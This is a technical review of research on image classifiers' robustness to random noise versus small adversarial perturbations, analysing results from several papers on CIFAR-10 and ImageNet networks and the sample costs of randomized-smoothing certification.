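*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) concludes that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Gaussian noise is only one of the ten common perturbations it considers, which also include rotations, blur, colour changes and partly covered objects. Its conclusion therefore bears more on the broader claim about corruptions than on the half-space formula, which covers only additive Gaussian noise. For the same reason, the results for fog and contrast are not evidence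 against the formula.

### Ordinary mistakes and adversarial ones

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared adversarial errors with a network's ordinary mistakes. They generated pictures of curves and trained networks to tell whether a curve crosses itself. A program computed the true labels, so they had practically unlimited data without labelling mistakes. They could also measure how hard a picture is by how much its curve would have to change before the true label changed.

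A network trained on 66 million pictures of 60 by 60 pixels was 98.75% accurate on new ones. Its mistakes were mostly on hard cases. About 53% of the misclassified curves were within the smallest tested distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all curves. An attack of ℓ2 size 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. It worked on almost any picture, including very easy ones.

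This is good evidence that adversarial errors differ from errors on clean test pictures. But Ford and colleagues base their argument on errors in noise, and the same study supports that argument. After Kindermans and Staats trained a network with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.08, its accuracy under the same attack was 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly hard cases. A result like this is expected from the half-space formula, which predicts that a picture withstands an attack of size 0.15 if f misclassifies less than 3% of its noisy copies at σ = 0.08.

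The paper's explanation is that the attacked pictures are unlike anything the drawing program can produce, so the network never learned how to label them. When an attacker could change only the shape of the curve, accuracy stayed at or above 94.8%. Training with noise gives the network labelled examples in the space around the curves.

Noise training worked much better here than on photographs, and a likely reason is that Kindermans and Staats had enough data that they never had to use a training picture twice. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.15, it reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training pictures but only 77.5% on noisy test pictures.

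Higher resolution makes the task harder. For images of 120 by 120 pixels, the equivalent attack has size 0.30, and the noise-trained network was 88.52% accurate under that attack. Kindermans and Staats don't expect the method to scale indefinitely.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) try to explain why networks assign so much of the space around a picture to wrong labels. They study the set of all images that a network confidently gives a certain label. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimate that this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural pictures of one category vary in only about 20. They argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the space, so every picture is close to the set for every label. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets tended to be more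 robust.

This fits the half-space model, since a half-space also extends in every dimension. But dimension alone doesn't explain how close the errors are. In the simplified model of Salvatore and colleagues, a random point is still about 7 away from a set with the full number of dimensions, whereas attacks on the CIFAR-10 examples above needed changes of less than 0.2.

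## Networks that withstand large random noise and fail under small attacks

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues make the strongest case that accuracy under random noise is a misleading measure of adversarial robustness. Their networks classified images correctly after large random changes but failed after much smaller changes chosen by an attacker. They conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to find adversarial examples or train networks to resist them, and that defences based on it need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Most of their evidence is compatible with the half-space formula, and their claim about the number of samples doesn't apply to smoothing certificates.

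### The chance of crossing a flat boundary

Suppose a picture with n coordinates lies at distance d from a flat boundary, and the noise moves it to a random point in a ball of radius kd around it, where k is at least 1. Theorem 1 of Sutton and colleagues states that the noisy picture lands beyond the boundary with probability at most

½ · (1 − 1/k²)^(n/2).

The part of the ball beyond the boundary is a cap that fits inside half of a smaller ball. The smaller ball has radius d√(k² − 1) and is centred on the boundary point nearest to the picture. The volume of a ball is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so comparing the volumes of the two balls gives the bound.

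In three dimensions, noise up to twice as long as the shortest attack crosses the boundary about 16% of the time. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, the chance is below 10⁻¹⁹². Even noise ten times as long as the attack crosses it less than once in ten million tries. Gaussian noise of the same typical length gives almost the same results, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface.

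### Sampled data, curved boundaries and margins

Sutton and colleagues extend this from one picture to whole classes by drawing each of two classes of points from its own ball of radius 1. The centres are 2d apart, with a flat boundary halfway between them. The points needn't be spread evenly, but their density can exceed the uniform density by at most a constant factor. The balls may overlap heavily. But nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any given plane through its centre, so a typical point is still on the correct side of the boundary, about d from it.

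For evenly spread points, 10,000 dimensions and d = 0.05, the theorems guarantee that

- the classifier is right on at least 99.9998% of points
- at least 99.9998% of points are within 0.1 of an error
- random noise of length 0.5 causes an error at most 0.4% of the time (the true rate is about four in a million).

Attacks also transfer between points. A change that pushes one point 0.1 past the boundary also pushes more than 99.99% of the other points in its class across it, because the shortest path across a flat boundary has the same direction from every point in the class.

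*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises earlier theorems showing that most points lie close to an error. In this model, random noise also rarely reaches that error.

Another theorem allows any data distribution and a curved boundary, provided that the boundary's slope relative to some plane never exceeds a limit L. The theorem is informative only if typical points are farther from the boundary than about L times the length of the noise. If the noise is ten times as long as the distance from typical points to the boundary, the slope has to stay below about 1 in 10. The paper doesn't measure this slope for any network, so it is unclear whether the theorem covers real networks.

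Sutton and colleagues also give a model in which random noise does cause errors. The classes are the two halves of a ball, with no margin between them. In n dimensions, a typical point is only about 1/√n from the boundary, and the noise's component towards the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so the chance of an error doesn't vanish as n grows. For noise of length s, it tends to arctan(s)/π, which is about 15% for s = 0.5.

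(The lower bound they print for this limit is too large by a factor of 2. For very long noise it approaches 100%, but the noise is as likely to point away from the boundary as towards it, so it can't cause errors more than half the time. The conclusion that the chance stays above zero is correct.)

They infer that the margin hides adversarial examples from random noise. It is probably simpler to consider the ratio of the noise's length to the distance to the boundary. Without a margin, the median point in 3,072 dimensions is 0.012 from the boundary, so noise of length 0.5 is 41 times as long as the attack. At the same ratio, a point with a margin would also be misclassified about 9% of the time.

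### 2,000 random changes per picture

Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two-class tasks, such as cats against aeroplanes, and trained a network on each. Their attack computes the gradient of the loss once, then tries 256 evenly spaced step sizes in that direction, up to an ℓ2 length of 5. The size of the attack is the smallest step that changes the label.

For each picture that they could attack in this way, they tried 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the attack. They did the same with Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), German traffic signs, and two pretrained ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19. The last three columns give the share of attackable test pictures for which at least one of the 2,000 changes caused an error. The first three rows are medians over several two-class tasks.

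| Data | Attackable | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.10% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | about 0 | about 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | about 0 | about 0 | 1.4% |

These figures count pictures, and the share of random changes that cause an error is much lower. One picture of a cat counts as a failure at 10 times because 83 of its 2,000 random changes (4.15%) caused an error. A picture of an aeroplane counts as a failure because only four of its changes (0.2%) did.

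The results also vary widely between tasks. At 10 times the attack size, the CIFAR-10 figure ranges from 6.4% to 45.1% across the nine tasks included in the median.

### Ten times the attack size is still short

By the half-space formula, random noise must be √n/2.33 times as long as the attack to cause a 1% error rate. This factor is about 24 on CIFAR-10, as in the previous section, and about 167 on ImageNet's colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. For an error rate of one in 2,000, the noise must still be 17 times as long as the attack on CIFAR-10 and 118 times as long on ImageNet.

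Sutton and colleagues stopped at noise 10 times the attack size, where the formula predicts that errors are rare. Their results are therefore not evidence against Ford and colleagues, who increase the noise until 1% of the copies fail and then estimate the distance. Both papers rely on the same geometry. A network that makes no errors at 10 times the attack size can still make many at 24 times, which would reveal its weakness to small attacks.

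The noise test works best for pictures that are very close to an error, because light noise is enough for them. The attack on the cat picture had a length of 1.94, so the formula would require noise with σ = 0.83 for a 1% error rate. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that much noise would leave little of the cat visible, and an error would no longer mean much.

Blind sampling is also inefficient because it tries random directions one at a time. An attacker who can freely combine m = 2,000 random directions can find an error at about 1.24 times the distance to the nearest one on CIFAR-10, and at 8.7 times on ImageNet, according to the √(n/m) rule of Fawzi and colleagues. Trying the same directions separately requires a far larger change to the image.

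### More errors than a flat boundary predicts

Noise caused errors on many more pictures than it would have if the decision boundary near each picture were flat and lay at the distance the attack found.

| Data and noise length | Predicted share of pictures | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 times | about 0 | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 times | about 0 | 2.57% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 times | 0.003% | 40.57% |
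| ImageNet, 10 times | about 0 | 1.4% to 2.5% |

The most likely reason on CIFAR-10 is that the attack often missed the nearest error. The attack follows a single gradient, so its size is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, as Sutton and colleagues acknowledge. If the nearest error were 61% as far away as the one the attack found, noise at 10 times the attack size would produce an error for about half of the pictures.

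In one traffic-sign task, random changes no larger than the attack's own caused errors on 1.84% of attackable test pictures, so the attack had missed a closer error on each of these pictures. The attack's step sizes are also about 0.02 apart, so it cannot measure distances smaller than that.

The two example pictures fit this explanation. Given their error rates in noise, the half-space formula gives a distance to the nearest error of 0.61 for the cat and 0.20 for the aeroplane, while the attack sizes were 1.94 and 0.39. A stronger attack with many steps could show whether those closer errors exist.

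Missed errors are a less convincing explanation for ImageNet. The nearest error would have to be about 11 times closer than the attack suggests for noise 10 times the size of the attack to have an even chance of hitting one. That may be true of a few pictures that lie almost on a boundary, but other causes probably contribute.

The boundary may curve towards the picture, so that large noise reaches it in many directions. Fawzi and colleagues plotted slices of several networks' boundaries and found that the boundaries were nearly flat, except at junctions where those of different classes meet. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a network trained on it may have many such junctions. Heavy noise also produces pictures unlike any in the training data, and a network may give many of them the same wrong label.

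The CIFAR-10 results don't show which explanation matters more. Noise at 10 times the attack size caused errors for only 6% to 7% of pictures in the three tasks with the smallest average attack sizes (0.37 to 0.67), but for more than 40% in five tasks with average sizes between 0.77 and 1.41. Larger attacks mean larger noise, which may reach curved parts of the boundary, but the larger attacks may also overshoot by more.

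Whatever the cause, noise is a better warning sign for these networks than Theorem 1 suggests.

### Training with noise

Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with uniform noise and tested them on pictures without noise. The table shows their test results, averaged over nine two-class tasks. The first column gives the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value.

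| Training noise | Accuracy, no attack | Attackable | Average attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 0.06 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| 0.29 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| 0.58 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

They conclude that noise training does little against attacks and greatly reduces accuracy. The loss of accuracy is clear, but part of it may come from their setup. Every training picture had full-strength noise, so the networks were never trained on clean pictures like those in the test. Ford and colleagues instead chose a random noise level between zero and a maximum, so their training also included pictures with very little noise.

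The evidence on robustness is weaker because a picture counts as attackable if any change up to length 5 causes an error. A change of that length can switch 25 colour values from 0 to 1. If training increased the distance to the nearest error from 0.2 to 2, the picture would still count as attackable, even though an attack would need a change ten times as large.

The average attack size is more informative, but oddly it falls by almost half with light training noise and then rises again. Light noise may really have made the networks easier to attack, or it may have made the gradient a better guide to the nearest error, so that a one-step attack overshot by less. The many-step attack of Ford and colleagues is more reliable, and it found errors farther away after noise training.

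### Does smoothing need exponentially many samples?

Sutton and colleagues argue that defences based on random noise, including the smoothing methods of Li and colleagues and of Cohen and colleagues, need exponentially many samples to find even one that changes the label. They infer from this that defending reliably against attacks also takes an exponential amount of computation.

The first claim is right if the noise stays at a fixed multiple of the attack size while the number of pixels grows. The second doesn't follow, because certification only requires estimating p_A, not finding an error of the base classifier. Noisy copies that keep the right label are evidence for a high p_A, and the precision of the estimate depends on the number of copies, not the number of pixels.

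If a flat decision boundary lies at distance d from an image and the Gaussian noise has σ = d, the classifier labels a noisy copy correctly with probability p_A = 84%. If 841 of 1,000 noisy copies get the right label, the certified radius is 0.85d at 99.9% confidence. This radius is the same for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

The certificate works even when sampling finds no errors. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise ten times as long as the attack has σ = 0.18d. If all 2,000 noisy copies get the right label, the certified radius is 2.7σ, or 0.49d. This means, with 99.9% confidence, that no attack shorter than about half the distance to the boundary changes the smoothed classifier's label. On ImageNet, σ is 0.026d and the certified radius is 0.07d.

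The number of samples limits the radius. The next table shows how many copies must all agree for a given radius at 99.9% confidence.

| Certified radius | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | about 300 |
| 3σ | about 5,100 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | about 24 million |
| 6σ | about 7 billion |

Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 noisy copies, which is the right order of magnitude. The number of copies grows exponentially with the square of the ratio of the radius to σ. The number of pixels matters only if σ has to shrink as pixels are added, as it does when the total length of the noise is fixed. With noise ten times as long as the attack, certifying the full distance d would take about 460 million copies on CIFAR-10 and an impossible number on ImageNet. With σ = d/2, certification takes a few hundred thousand copies at most on either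 dataset, because p_A is then 97.7% and a radius just short of 2σ is enough.

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, find that using 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly reduces the radius by only about 20%. The reduction depends on p_A. Going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 shrinks the radius by about 12% if 90% of the copies agree, and by about 35% if all of them do.

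A defender who cares about only one radius can save more computation. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) starts with a small batch of noisy copies and draws a much larger one only if the first is too small either to certify the radius or to conclude that certification will probably fail.

The harder requirement is for the base classifier to be accurate under noise much longer than the attack. With σ = d, the noise is typically 55 times as long as d on CIFAR-10 and 388 times as long on ImageNet. Taking more noise samples doesn't help a network that fails under such noise.

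Smoothing also doesn't move a flat boundary, so in the setting of Theorem 1 an attack just longer than d succeeds against both the base classifier and the smoothed one. Sutton and colleagues are therefore right that adding noise at test time wouldn't protect such a network against the attacks they found. The radius can grow only if training moves the boundary away from the picture.
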